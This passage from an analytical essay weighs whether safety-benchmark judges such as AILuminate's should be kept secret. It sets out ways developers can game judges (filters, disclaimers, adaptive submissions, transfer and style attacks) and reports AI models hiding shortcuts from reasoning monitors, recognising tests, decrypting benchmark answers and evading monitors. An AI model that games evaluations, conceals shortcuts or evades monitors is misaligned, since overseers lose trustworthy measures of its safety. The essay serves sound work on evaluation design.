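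So a developer with access to the judge can raise its system's score by more than it improves the system's safety, and how much more depends on how it uses the judge. But it can do some of this with only the published rubric. Under AILuminate's rubric, medical, legal, financial and electoral advice is acceptable if the answer includes a disclaimer anywhere, and labellers are told not to consider whether the advice is accurate. A system could give a dangerously wrong dose of a medicine, add that the user should consult a doctor, and satisfy that part of the rubric. Prompts in this advice category make up 1,000 of the 12,000 official prompts.

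A system could also refuse to discuss any of the twelve hazards. MLCommons forbids developers from tuning their systems this way and can permanently ban those who do. Hiding the judge doesn't prevent either trick, because neither depends on the judge's mistakes.

### How much hiding the judge prevents

A developer without the judge can still install another filter. Suppose this filter also misses 10% of harmful answers, but its mistakes are independent of the judge's. It leaves 20 harmful answers too. The judge then catches 90% of them, or 18, so the score is 0.18%, close to the true figure of 0.2%, and the grade is Very Good.

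If the judge also misses half of the 20 answers that the filter misses, it will catch only 10. The score will be 0.1%, which earns the top grade.

| Developer's filter | Harmful answers left | Caught by the judge | Score | Grade if the reference score is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 180 | 1.8% | Fair |
| Equally good, independent mistakes | 20 | 18 | 0.18% | Very Good |
| Equally good, half its misses shared | 20 | 10 | 0.1% | Excellent |
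| The judge itself | 20 | 0 | 0% | Excellent |

If *r* is the share of answers that are still harmful after filtering, and *c* is the share of those that the judge misses, the score is *r*(1 − *c*). All three filters in the table give the same *r*, so users are equally safe with each. The scores differ only because *c* rises from 10% to 50% to 100%. To earn an Excellent, the developer would have to reduce the number of harmful answers from 20 to 11 if the judge's mistakes were independent of the filter's, but could leave it at 20 if the judge missed half of the harmful answers that the filter missed.

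Secrecy therefore protects the score only to the extent that it keeps the developer's mistakes different from the judge's. MLCommons can withhold its ensemble, but it can't stop developers from using similar models. Ghosh and colleagues considered Llama Guard, WildGuard, AegisGuard and ShieldGemma, all widely available guard models, as starting points for the ensemble. They don't say which they chose, but MLCommons describes the ensemble as a combination of "best-in-class open safety evaluator models". Fine-tuning will have changed some of these models' mistakes, but probably not all of them.

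A determined developer could also imitate the fine-tuning. It could collect answers to similar prompts, hire people to label them using the published rubric, and train the same open models on the results. The licence for the practice prompts forbids training a system on them, but a developer could write its own prompts.

Shared mistakes can also arise by accident. A developer that installs Llama Guard to protect its customers will get an inflated score if the ensemble contains a version of Llama Guard that makes the same mistakes. The developer can't avoid this by picking a different filter, because MLCommons doesn't disclose which models the ensemble contains.

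The size of the overlap depends partly on how the ensemble combines its members' verdicts. Suppose that it fails an answer if any member objects, and that it misses 20 of the 200 harmful answers. Every member must also miss those 20, so if one member misses 40 on its own, the 40 include the 20. A developer who filters with that member alone will leave 40 harmful answers, and the ensemble will catch only 20 of them. The score will be 0.2% when the true figure is 0.4%, even though the developer has only one of the ensemble's models. Under a majority vote the overlap could be smaller, which gives MLCommons a reason to withhold the combination rule as well as the models.

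Besides relying on secrecy, MLCommons does not let developers run the official test on demand, and it has people check a sample of the answers. If people read a random 1,000 of the 10,000 answers from the developer who filters with the judge itself, they can expect to find two harmful answers that the judge passed, with about a 12% chance of finding none. With the independent filter, the judge would have passed only two harmful answers in all 10,000, so the readers would probably find none.

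Such a check would work even if every developer had the judge. But somebody would have to read 1,000 answers for every system, and two harmful ones would be weak grounds for accusing a company of gaming. Hiding the judge takes MLCommons much less labour, so an operator would understandably want to do it even if it prevents only some of the gaming.

### When people have to guess the rule

Hiding a rule can also lead honest people to fail. Researchers in strategic classification, a branch of machine learning, study decisions about people who change how they appear to get a better result. Most assume that these people know the rule. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) examines what happens when people have to guess it.

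Their main example is a bank that approves loans. Applicants can improve their credit scores without becoming more likely to repay, for instance by holding several credit cards. Suppose that applicants with a natural score of 0 or more are creditworthy, and that every applicant is willing to add up to 2 points. If the bank announces a cut-off of 2, everybody who starts at 0 or above can reach it and nobody else can. The bank therefore makes no mistakes, though many creditworthy applicants have to inflate their scores.

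Now suppose the bank keeps the same cut-off but hides it, and applicants estimate it from their friends' results. If they think it is 1.9, those who start at 0 will raise their scores to 1.9 and fail. Those who start at 1.95 will think they have already passed, do nothing and also fail. The bank will reject every creditworthy applicant who started below 2. If natural scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, that is 48% of all applicants, even though the estimate was wrong by only 0.1. If applicants think the cut-off is 2.1 instead, the bank will wrongly reject only the 4% who start between 0 and 0.1.

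Ghalme and colleagues call the resulting increase in the bank's error rate the "price of opacity". If *f* is the bank's rule and *f̂* is the applicants' estimate of it, the increase is err(*f*, *f̂*) − err(*f*, *f*). A positive value means the bank would make fewer errors by publishing the rule. In a simulation with the same distribution of scores, the increase was about 0.5 when applicants had seen only a few results, and it levelled off at about 0.3 after they had seen around 100.

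Ghalme and colleagues also used records of 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, a lending website. Secrecy lowered the classifier's accuracy by about 9 percentage points when each applicant had few examples to learn from, and by about 4 points when each had 4,096. They conclude that firms have good reason to be transparent, although they also constructed a population for which secrecy improved accuracy.

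Their general condition is that the price is positive if secrecy changes the outcome for more than twice as many people as the open rule gets wrong. Hiding a rule can turn passes into failures but never failures into passes, because an applicant who knows the rule will pass if they can, and ignorance can't create a new way to pass. Failing an unqualified applicant improves the bank's decisions, but every unqualified applicant who passes under the open rule is already one of its errors. Most of the people whose outcome changes must therefore be qualified, so secrecy adds more errors than it removes.

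For a safety judge, this reasoning supports secrecy more than the conclusion about banks suggests. Passing here means that the judge marks an answer as safe. If hiding the judge can only remove passes, it can lower the false-safe rate but not raise it, so the only downside is more false-unsafe errors. A bank may consider the two kinds of mistake equally bad, but someone deciding whether to release a system that might help with chemical weapons would probably consider false-safe errors worse.

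Several of the assumptions also fit judges poorly. One is that creditworthy applicants need to know the bank's cut-off, because the bank has raised it to allow for inflated scores. A system that politely refuses to write a fraudulent text message can pass without knowing anything about the judge. The assumption is more realistic for harmless but borderline answers, such as a factual account of how a crime works, especially if the operator has made the judge strict to keep its false-safe rate low. In that case secrecy would hurt helpful systems the most, and their developers might respond by making them refuse more.

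The bank also designed its rule to work even when everybody knows it, whereas MLCommons hides its ensemble because a developer could defeat it by installing a copy. The price of opacity would be more relevant to an operator whose judge could already withstand publication. Finally, applicants in the model can't become more creditworthy, but developers can make their systems safer, and benchmarks are meant to encourage this.

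### Publishing part of the rule

An operator can also disclose part of a rule. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) studies a decision-maker who truthfully announces a set of rules that includes the real one. In one of its examples, this works better than either publishing the rule or saying nothing.

Two people apply to a decision-maker whose real cut-off is 0.5. One is unqualified and scores 0, while the other is qualified and scores 0.4. Each gains 1 from passing and loses the amount by which they raise their score, so going from 0 to 0.5 means losing 0.5. Both believe there is a 20% chance that the cut-off is 0.1, a 10% chance that it is 0.5 and a 70% chance that it is 0.7.

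If the decision-maker publishes the cut-off, the unqualified applicant will give up 0.5 to gain 1, and will pass. If the decision-maker keeps it secret, this applicant will still pass, because their best choice is to go to 0.7. That guarantees a pass and a net gain of 0.3, compared with an expected net gain of 0.1 from stopping at 0.1.

But suppose the decision-maker announces only that the cut-off isn't 0.7. The probability that it is 0.1 rises to two thirds. The unqualified applicant now expects a profit of 0.57 from stopping at 0.1 and 0.5 from continuing to 0.5, and so stops and fails. The qualified applicant continues from 0.4 to 0.5, because this costs only 0.1 and makes passing certain. They respond differently because the qualified applicant has less far to go.

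Cohen and colleagues also prove two general results for decisions based on a cut-off. If the only goal is to keep unqualified applicants out, which for a safety judge means minimising the false-safe rate, saying nothing about the rule works at least as well as publishing all of it. Publishing the whole rule is at least as good as any alternative when the only goal is to let qualified applicants in, which for a safety judge means minimising the false-unsafe rate.

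The proofs assume that applicants can be ranked on a single scale of quality, share the same beliefs and act only once. Developers have different information and learn from repeated tests. Their models' answers can't be ranked on a single scale either. Adding a disclaimer to a harmful answer may get it past a judge without making it any safer. MLCommons therefore can't use the results to decide how much to publish.

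One way to decide what to disclose is to ask, for each part of a judge, whether publishing it would help honest developers more than dishonest ones. AILuminate's hazard definitions pass this test fairly well, because developers need them to know what to fix, and they reveal little about the ensemble's mistakes. The case for publishing the names of the guard models that MLCommons considered is weaker, because the names would help a developer build a similar judge without helping anyone make a system safer.

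The economist Edward Lazear considered a related choice, whether to announce what an exam will cover. His paper *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (2006) compares this to telling drivers where the police are. Suppose a 100-mile road has enough police to watch 10 miles, and the fine for speeding on a watched mile is $50. If the locations are secret, the expected fine for speeding is $5 per mile. A driver who values speeding at $3 per mile will obey the limit everywhere, while one who values it at $8 will speed everywhere. If the police announce their locations, both drivers will obey the limit on the 10 watched miles and speed on the other 90.

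Secrecy is better for drivers who don't mind slowing down, and an announcement is better for those who mind a lot. Lazear draws the same conclusion about exams. Pupils who find learning hard do better if they know exactly what the exam requires, while more able pupils do better with a vaguer standard.

For a safety judge, the miles could stand for kinds of harmful answer and the police for the judge's ability to recognise them. A large company that can afford to fix every kind will do so if it doesn't know which ones the judge recognises. A small laboratory might give up if it has to fix everything, but would fix the kinds on a published list. A judge that misses only 10% of the kinds is like a police force that watches 90 of the 100 miles, which makes the expected fine $45 per mile. Announcing the watched miles would then improve behaviour only among drivers who value speeding at between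 $45 and $50 per mile. Secrecy would work better for drivers who value it below $45, but its only benefit would be good behaviour on the last 10 miles.

Lazear's analogy leaves out a benefit of publication. A driver knows when the car is speeding, but a small laboratory may not know which of its system's answers are harmful, and a copy of a good judge would help it find them. The analogy also concerns which topics an examiner tests, so it applies more directly to AILuminate's prompts than to its judge. MLCommons has compromised on the prompts by announcing the hazards and keeping the questions secret.

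### A simulated market of benchmarks

Dave and colleagues built a simulation to study how private benchmarks would affect a whole market. Six AI companies compete for 51 groups of customers over 40 monthly rounds, and the simulation also includes investors, a regulator and the press. The companies divide their budgets between research, safety and product development. Thirteen benchmarks score the companies on six abilities, including reasoning, knowledge and safety, and each benchmark weights these abilities differently. In some runs language models made the decisions for the companies, the regulator and the investors, and in others fixed rules did.

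The researchers compared runs in which all thirteen benchmarks were public with runs in which all were private. For each benchmark, they measured the gap between a company's published score and the satisfaction of the customers whose needs the benchmark matched best. When language models made the decisions, keeping the benchmarks private narrowed the gap on ten of them. It widened the gap on instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning, and did so in all ten pairs of runs.

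The public version of the clinical reasoning benchmark gave most of its weight to knowledge, and the private version moved some of that weight to reasoning. The companies were better at reasoning because the benchmarks as a whole rewarded it more. Their scores rose, but their systems were no more useful to customers who needed medical knowledge.

The ten gaps narrowed mostly because the private benchmarks measured something slightly different. The narrowing had little to do with companies gaming less, so it is weak evidence for secrecy. When Dave and colleagues made the benchmarks private without changing the weights, the gaps no longer narrowed consistently, and each one widened in 40% to 70% of runs. In the runs with fixed rules, at least 93% of the change came from applying different weights to the same abilities.

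Secrecy could still affect real companies. The change in weights stood in for several things at once, including memorised questions and training aimed at a particular kind of test. The researchers didn't instruct the simulated companies to target the hidden weights, and they present their results as hypotheses for others to test. They also hid questions and weights, not judges. Customer satisfaction is a poor measure of safety when other people are at risk, since a customer who gets help with fraud may be satisfied.

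The finding about weights still matters because a hidden judge may also measure something slightly different from its published rubric. An ensemble that penalised blunt language more than the rubric required would favour systems that phrase harmful advice politely. The simulation's designers changed the weights on purpose and could trace the effect on each score. The operator of a real judge could introduce such a difference by accident during fine-tuning, and a developer with only the rubric and a grade could not trace it.

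## What can be learned about a judge without being shown it

Developers can learn about a judge they can't download, though the case for secrecy assumes otherwise. An operator who hides a judge still publishes its scores and often builds it from models that anybody can obtain. Some operators also return a verdict on each answer, which a developer can use for training. The system under test may also detect that it is being graded.

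### Published scores

Machine-learning researchers usually set some data aside to check how a finished model handles examples it hasn't seen. The check is reliable the first time. If they adjust the model in response to the result and test again on the same data, the new model depends partly on that data, and its score starts to overstate how well it handles unseen examples. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) studied this problem in *The Reusable Holdout*.

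In a hypothetical safety benchmark with 12,000 prompts, a developer has two harmful answers to each prompt that differ only in wording, and the judge passes exactly one of them. If the developer picks at random, about 50% will pass. The developer submits 1,000 random selections and learns only whether each one scored above or below 50%. Selections that scored above 50% contain slightly more of the wordings that pass, so the developer can count each one as a vote for the wordings it contains, and each of the others as a vote against. For each prompt, choosing the wording with more votes raises the pass rate to about 59%, although the answers are as harmful as before. The best of the 1,000 random selections would score only about 51.5%.

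Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, analyse a similar trick against the leaderboards of data science competitions. With *n* test examples and *k* submissions, the error in the scores grows roughly as √(ln *k* / *n*) if the competitor chose every submission in advance. If each submission can depend on earlier results, the error can grow as √(*k*/*n*). Their remedy is a leaderboard that shows a new score only when it beats the competitor's previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. The error then grows no faster than about (ln(*kn*)/*n*)<sup>1/3</sup>. For 12,000 prompts, and leaving out constant factors, the three formulas give:

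| Submissions | All chosen in advance | Each depends on earlier scores | Ladder leaderboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4% | 2.9% | 9.9% |
| 100 | 2.0% | 9.1% | 10.5% |
| 1,000 | 2.4% | 29% | 11.1% |
| 10,000 | 2.8% | 91% | 11.6% |

The constants are missing, so only the growth down each column means much. Ordinary scores become unreliable after a few hundred adaptive submissions, while the Ladder's guarantee starts out loose but hardly gets worse.

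Dwork and colleagues' remedy instead compares the score on a researcher's own data with the score on the hidden data. If the two are close, the researcher sees only the score on their own data, which reveals almost nothing about the hidden set. If they differ, the researcher sees the hidden score with random noise added.

### Counting the bits

Both remedies work by releasing less information, and an operator can measure the amount released in bits. AILuminate gives a system 13 five-level grades, one for each of twelve hazards and one overall. That allows 5¹³, or about 1.2 billion, possible reports, so one run reveals at most log₂ 5¹³ ≈ 30 bits. The real figure is lower, because some grades are much more common than others and the overall grade partly follows from the rest.

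If MLCommons instead returned a verdict on each of the 12,000 official prompts, one run could reveal up to 12,000 bits. A developer would need about 400 runs to learn as much from the grades. If the judge marked only 1% of answers as harmful, most verdicts would be predictable, and all 12,000 would carry only about 970 bits. Publishing the exact percentage for each hazard would reveal more than the grades but less than the individual verdicts, at no more than about 120 bits if each hazard has 1,000 prompts.

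In a companion paper from 2015, Dwork and colleagues proved that if a developer has received *B* bits about a test with *n* prompts, then with 95% probability the next score will be better than the same system's score on fresh prompts of the same kind by at most √((*B* ln 2 + ln 20)/2*n*). This limit is 3.2 percentage points after one AILuminate report and 9.4 after ten. After a single run with every verdict returned, it could be as high as 59 points, which guarantees almost nothing. These are worst cases, and even the lowest limit is far too loose to certify a top grade, which requires 0.1% or less. But they show how quickly detailed feedback can make a test unreliable.

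The formula covers only what a developer learns about particular prompts. Finding a general weakness in the judge takes much less information. Suppose a developer submits two versions of a system, identical except that the second adds a disclaimer to its risky answers. If the first gets a Fair and the second a Very Good, the developer has probably learned something that will also work on next year's prompts, unlike the gains in the example with two wordings, which new prompts would cancel. The comparison needed only one bit.

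An operator should therefore give coarse feedback and allow few submissions, and limiting submissions matters more. Coarse grades hide small improvements, except when a system scores so close to a boundary that a small improvement can move it to the next grade. The limit must also cover unreleased versions, since a developer could otherwise test twenty and release the best.

### Practising on a similar judge

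A developer can learn about a secret judge without submitting anything to it by practising on another judge. Answers that fool one model often fool another that nobody has examined, which researchers call transfer. Judges fine-tuned from the same base model are especially likely to share faults.

Al Masoud and colleagues reviewed 863 works on the security of model judges and selected 45, several of which describe attacks. In *Optimization-based Prompt Injection Attack to LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024), Shi, Yuan and colleagues used the weights of several open judges to make them prefer a chosen answer in most trials. In *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?* (2024), Raina, Liusie and Gales used the weights of one small model to find changes that also raised scores from larger judges they hadn't used in the search. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024), Zheng, Pang and colleagues knew the judge's instructions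 but had neither its weights nor the test questions. They gave the same fixed reply to every question and achieved a win rate of 86.5% with OpenAI's GPT-4 as the judge.

These judges rated how good an answer was, not whether it was harmful. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed comparison, also tested judges of this kind, using 15 attacks. Eight of the attacks make the same kind of change to every answer and need no information from the judge. The other seven search for a change that works, using a model's weights, its probabilities or the scores it returns.

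The researchers began with four open judges and a set of deliberately poor translations. The strongest fixed attack raised the score in 94.55% of trials, counting any rise, however small, that a change in quality didn't explain. When the judges had to choose between a poor translation and a good one under the same attack, they failed to choose the good one 51.06% of the time, which is no better than chance. Attacks computed from a model's weights transferred poorly. After allowing for changes in quality, these attacks lowered the average score from all four judges, although a longer search might have done better.

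Hiding a judge's weights would therefore have helped only against attacks fitted to those weights, not against the fixed ones. Hiding which model was the judge wouldn't have helped much either. Li and colleagues tried seven attacks on ten judges, and even the most resistant judge gave a higher score in 62% of trials on average. As a group, models fine-tuned for judging (75.5%) were no safer than general-purpose ones (75.6%).

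The judge's instructions made a much bigger difference. One attack on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B led to the wrong choice in 6.67% of trials under one widely used set of instructions and in 73.33% under another. With Mistral-7B, the same attack's success rate ranged from 37.5% to 96.25%. So a developer who practises on the right model with the wrong instructions may get a badly misleading result, which is a reason to keep the instructions secret. But an operator may gain more by improving them. Li and colleagues searched for better instructions by replacing one component at a time, and reduced the 96.25% success rate to 14.17%. They didn't test attackers who knew the defences and adapted to them, so it isn't clear how much of that improvement would remain if the instructions were published.

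Three attacks caused the wrong choice in about 70% of trials with summaries of text or code, but in only about 30% with mathematics, logic and factual knowledge. Deciding whether an answer is harmful seems closer to grading a summary than to checking a calculation, so safety judges may be among the easier ones to attack. These figures are not enough to infer their actual error rates.

### A closed commercial judge

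Li and colleagues also tested a judge whose workings they couldn't see. Alibaba Cloud sells a grading service, PAI-Judge, in a standard and a "Plus" version. The company doesn't disclose which model version the service runs, what instructions the model is given, how its scores are combined or what defenses it has. A customer submits an answer and gets back scores from 0 to 10 for accuracy, fluency, consistency, relevance and helpfulness, plus an overall score.

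The researchers first tried five of the fixed attacks and one they had developed by searching on other judges. None of the six changed the scores much. They then used a small open model to rewrite a flawed answer repeatedly, guided only by the scores, while leaving its errors in place. That didn't reliably raise the scores either. When they combined the rewritten answer with another technique, still without changing the errors, the standard service's overall score varied between about 4 and 8, depending on the details of the attack. The Plus version's overall score varied between about 1 and 8.

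Hiding the details may have stopped the ready-made attacks, but Li and colleagues couldn't tell whether the cause was secrecy or a filter that would have worked just as well if the details had been public. The later attack succeeded even though nobody had discovered the model or its instructions. It needed many attempts, because the scores fell as well as rose and an attacker would have to keep the best result. If the six scores are whole numbers, each attempt returned up to 6 × log₂ 11 ≈ 21 bits of information, compared with at most 30 for an AILuminate report on 12,000 answers.

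The experiment used a single flawed answer, so it can't show how often such an attack works. But it shows that an operator who hides nearly everything about a judge can still reveal a lot by returning detailed scores on demand. An attacker who got one grade every few months couldn't have carried out the same search.

### Training against a judge

A system can adapt to a judge's weaknesses during training without anyone looking for them. Suppose that 10% of a system's harmful answers begin with a disclaimer, and that the judge passes 60% of those and 40% of the rest. The developer keeps the answers that pass, retrains the system to produce the same mix, and repeats. Each round multiplies the odds of a disclaimer by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. After five rounds, 46% of the harmful answers begin with a disclaimer, and after ten rounds 87% do. The judge then passes 57% of harmful answers instead of 42%,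 and the developer may never notice the pattern.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a formal framework for measuring pressures like this one, so that developers can see which parts of reinforcement learning make a trait more common. Without such measurements, a developer who sees the pass rate rise can't easily tell whether the system has become safer or only changed its style.

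Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and one that takes a shortcut, such as changing a test so that faulty code passes, often mentions it there. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a real case in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to this written reasoning during a training run. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and was not part of any model that Google released.

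During the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number it didn't mention roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the penalty couldn't affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often, so the penalty probably caused the change. Google uses the incident to explain why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

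The model had no copy of whatever detected its shortcuts. It received only rewards and penalties, but these were enough to remove the evidence of the shortcuts while the model kept taking them. A safety judge that supplies training rewards is in a similar position, so hiding its weights from the system wouldn't protect the judge.

The comparison is weaker for a judge that only grades a benchmark. Google's model received feedback throughout training, whereas a system tested on AILuminate gets no reward from the test. The penalty also applied to the model's reasoning, which a model can change without changing what it does. A benchmark judge usually reads the answer itself, and sometimes the only way to satisfy it is to leave out the harmful part. Even with judges that read the reasoning, the result may depend on how heavily the developer trains against them. In experiments with coding agents,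 light training against a model that monitored their reasoning improved their behaviour, and concealment appeared with heavier training.

A secret benchmark judge is still vulnerable if a developer trains its system against a similar judge. A company that rewards its system using a judge built on Llama Guard may teach the system to exploit mistakes that the benchmark's judge also makes. As with a filter, this can happen by accident. The benchmark's operator can reduce the risk by using models that developers don't commonly train against, but it has to guess which those are.

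### When a system recognises the test

Systems sometimes detect that they are being tested, usually from the prompts or the surroundings rather than the judge, so keeping the judge secret doesn't prevent it. Suppose a system gives harmful answers to 1% of risky requests in ordinary use, but recognises 80% of the test prompts as a test and answers all of those safely. Its measured rate of harmful answers will be 0.2% even if the judge makes no mistakes, because the answers to the recognised prompts really are safe.

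Developers have started to measure models' awareness of being tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 includes a study of cases where the model suspected during training that it was being evaluated. Anthropic also suppressed the patterns inside the model that represent awareness of being tested, then repeated several behavioural tests, including tests for deception and flattering the user. This can show whether good behaviour depends on the model knowing it is being tested. Anthropic separately estimated how often the model was aware of a test without writing that down.

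That last estimate is useful because a model's reasoning is an incomplete record. Cheng points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over what it writes in its reasoning than any current model. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because no benchmark for this ability existed yet.

Claude Opus 4.6 also shows what a model can do once it has identified a test. BrowseComp is a benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. In March 2026 Anthropic corrected the model's scores on it after an improved check for cheating. In the version of the test where several copies of the model work together, Anthropic found that the copies had solved 11 problems in unintended ways. In two of these, according to Anthropic's accompanying engineering post, the model guessed that it was being tested, worked out which benchmark it was, and found and decrypted the answers.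 When Anthropic blocked the pages with the leaked answers and reran the 11 problems, the model still got 8 right, and the score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%.

Secrecy helps when the system being graded has web access. If the system recognises a benchmark with an open judge, it could look up the rubric, or even download the judge and try its answers on it. Keeping the judge secret would leave it nothing to download, even if it recognised the benchmark. The BrowseComp answers were encrypted but available, so they were protected only as long as nobody decrypted them.

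A system that knows it is being tested but hasn't seen the rubric has to guess which behavior will score well, and it may guess wrong. Google's Gemini models have sometimes taken undesirable actions in tests while reasoning that the situation was contrived, and in some cases that reasoning made the actions more likely. In one case, a model concluded that the test was measuring its ability to deceive and that it should pass. Awareness of a test can therefore make a score too low or too high, so an operator can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount.

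Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.6 was better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks without being noticed by automated monitors, although it didn't consider the model's overall behaviour a serious concern. If systems keep improving at this, some may evade a judge that monitors their actions, even if they have never seen it, just by predicting what any sensible monitor would look for.

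### What secrecy still buys

Secrecy works best against developers who would game a judge only if it were easy. A developer can install a public judge as a filter in an afternoon, perhaps without thinking of it as cheating. Without access to the judge, the developer must first build an imitation, and because the people working on it will know what it is for, the project is harder to excuse or keep quiet.

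A large AI company could easily afford to build an imitation of a secret judge, but a university group or a small start-up might not be able to. If three people each label 10,000 answers and spend a minute on each, the labeling takes 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work for one person, and training adds to the cost. Secrecy therefore restrains small developers more than large ones.

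Secrecy also delays people from learning about the judge, and the length of the delay depends on the feedback they receive. A company that submitted four models a year to AILuminate would need about a century to collect as many bits of information as one complete set of verdicts could contain, but it might find a single useful weakness within a year. An operator who expects this can replace the judge before the knowledge spreads, though old and new scores would then be harder to compare.

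Secrecy gives almost no protection against the fixed attacks in Li and colleagues' experiments, because those attacks require no knowledge of the particular judge. An operator can run them on its own judge before using it. If they work, the judge needs repair whether or not anyone outside has seen it.

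## Auditability: finding a judge's errors from outside

Auditability is how easily people other than the operator can find a judge's errors and estimate how common they are. An operator can attack its own judge in private, but readers of the scores then have to trust the operator to look hard for errors and report what it finds. Secrecy makes a judge less auditable, and this is the main argument for an open one.

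The auditability argument for publishing judges is that they make mistakes their makers miss, that outsiders with access find some of these mistakes, and that the operator then repairs the judge or readers give its scores less weight. If any of these premises fails, publishing a judge makes it easier for developers to game and gives everyone else little benefit. Researchers have shown many times that outsiders can find mistakes, but there is much less evidence that anyone repairs them.

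### A check against 6,642 human labels

The makers of a safety judge usually test it by comparing its verdicts with human labels on a fixed set of answers, and report high agreement. *A Coin Flip for Safety* questions whether this agreement holds when someone attacks the system under test, because attacks change what its answers look like.

The researchers sent 100 of HarmBench's 400 requests to four open models (Gemma-3-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-27B and Qwen-3-32B). They used two attacks that rely on a judge's ratings, Best-of-N and GCG-REINFORCE, and three others: sending the request unchanged several times, having a second model reword it, and appending characters found by an automated search. A judge called StrongREJECT then selected the answers for people to label. The researchers labelled 2,370 of these themselves, and outside labellers who had passed a ten-question quiz labelled the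 other 4,272. The researchers reviewed 90 of the outside labels and agreed with 95% of them.

The labellers found 1,437 answers harmful and 5,205 harmless. The paper gives these as 78% and 22%, but the percentages seem to be swapped, since 1,437 is 22% of the 6,642 total. The counts also fit the paper's remark that fewer answers received each higher harm rating. People therefore disagreed with StrongREJECT about nearly four in five of the flagged answers they read.

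The researchers then tried four other open judges: AegisGuard, JailJudge, Llama Guard 3 and the HarmBench classifier. For the main comparison, they used 2,746 of the labelled answers, half of them harmful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. On average, the judges did only slightly better than guessing. The HarmBench classifier correctly judged 58% of Gemma-27B's answers to unchanged requests and 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's.

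Moving the threshold wouldn't have helped much. If a judge's scores are informative, a randomly chosen harmful answer should usually score higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. When JailJudge scored answers from Llama-3.1-8B, this happened 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the attack. Combining the judges didn't solve the problem either, because on some requests they agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. When three judges misjudged an answer, the remaining one could be right as little as 17% of the time.

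These mistakes change which attacks look dangerous. Suppose a judge marks 90% of one attack's attempts as harmful and 60% of another's, but people agree with only 20% of those verdicts for the first attack and 50% for the second. The corrected success rates are 18% and 30%, so the order reverses. When the researchers corrected their own results this way, Best-of-N went from the highest success rate to the lowest in one comparison. Anyone who had used the uncorrected rates to decide which attack to defend against would have chosen the wrong attack.

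The near-chance accuracy applies only to answers that StrongREJECT had already flagged, which are harder to judge than most. If an attack produces 10,000 answers, and a judge is right about all 9,000 that are plain refusals but only 55% of the other 1,000, its overall accuracy is 95.5%. The high agreement that makers report can therefore be genuine. But an attack success rate depends almost entirely on the 1,000 answers that aren't plain refusals, where the judge is only slightly better than chance.

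The researchers left out proprietary models because companies update or withdraw them without notice, so nobody could be sure of repeating the study later. Submitting harmful queries for judgement also often led to account suspensions. Anyone auditing a judge built on a commercial model would face the same risk of suspension, since testing a safety judge means sending it harmful text. An operator who wanted such an audit would have to arrange an exemption for the auditor.

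### Stories, apologies and refusals

In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested whether an answer's style affects how judges grade it. They had a language model rewrite 100 human-labelled answers, half of them harmful, as a bulleted list, a news report and a story. A person who hadn't seen the original labels labelled the new versions and agreed with the old labels almost every time, so the rewriting hardly changed how harmful the answers were.

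The HarmBench classifier missed 6 of the 50 harmful answers in their original form and 18 when they read like stories, so its false-safe rate rose from 12% to 36%. ShieldGemma's misses rose from 25 to 35 and WildGuard's from 1 to 6. Llama Guard 3 missed one fewer harmful answer in story form but flagged three more harmless ones. Because the sample is small, another 50 answers might give noticeably different rates. But each judge graded the same answers in both forms, so the larger changes are less likely to be luck.

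WildGuard was the most accurate of the four judges on the original answers, at 93%. When Eiras and colleagues put harmless text before and after each answer, it judged all 50 harmful ones safe. Someone choosing a judge by its accuracy on ordinary answers would have picked one that was very easy to fool.

Apologies can have a similar effect. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested 11 judges, including OpenAI and Anthropic models whose weights are not public. They asked each judge which of two answers was safer. The answers were identical except that one began with an apology for being unable to respond, so the right verdict was always a tie. GPT-4 Turbo chose the apologetic answer 97 percentage points more often than the other, and GPT-4o chose it 83 points more often. Cohere's Command R favored the answer without the apology by 49 points, while Command R Plus, also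 from Cohere, was almost unaffected. Both researchers worked at Cohere.

Judges don't normally compare two nearly identical answers, so Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also ran a more realistic test on pairs of answers from different systems. Adding the apology to every answer from one system changed that system's win rate by up to 15 percentage points. Judges that agreed more closely with human labels were not consistently harder to sway.

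A panel of three judges did better than most single judges. The researchers chose its members partly for their opposing biases, which they knew about only because they had tested each model separately. The panel still favoured apologies somewhat. If an operator hides a panel's members and how it combines their votes, outsiders can't tell whether the biases cancel or add up.

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four open judges on 596 answers that people had labelled. One was the HarmBench classifier, and the others were small general-purpose models with a short set of instructions. The rates below follow from Gao's figures:

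| Who judged the answers | Share marked as harmful | False-safe rate | False-unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 45% | – | – |
| HarmBench classifier | 53% | 3% | 16% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 36% | 35% | 13% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8% | 83% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3% | 94% | 1% |

Gao did not tune the instructions, and better ones might have helped the general-purpose models. But a reader who doesn't know which judge was used can't tell whether a published score of 8% reflects a fairly safe system or a judge like Qwen2.5-7B.

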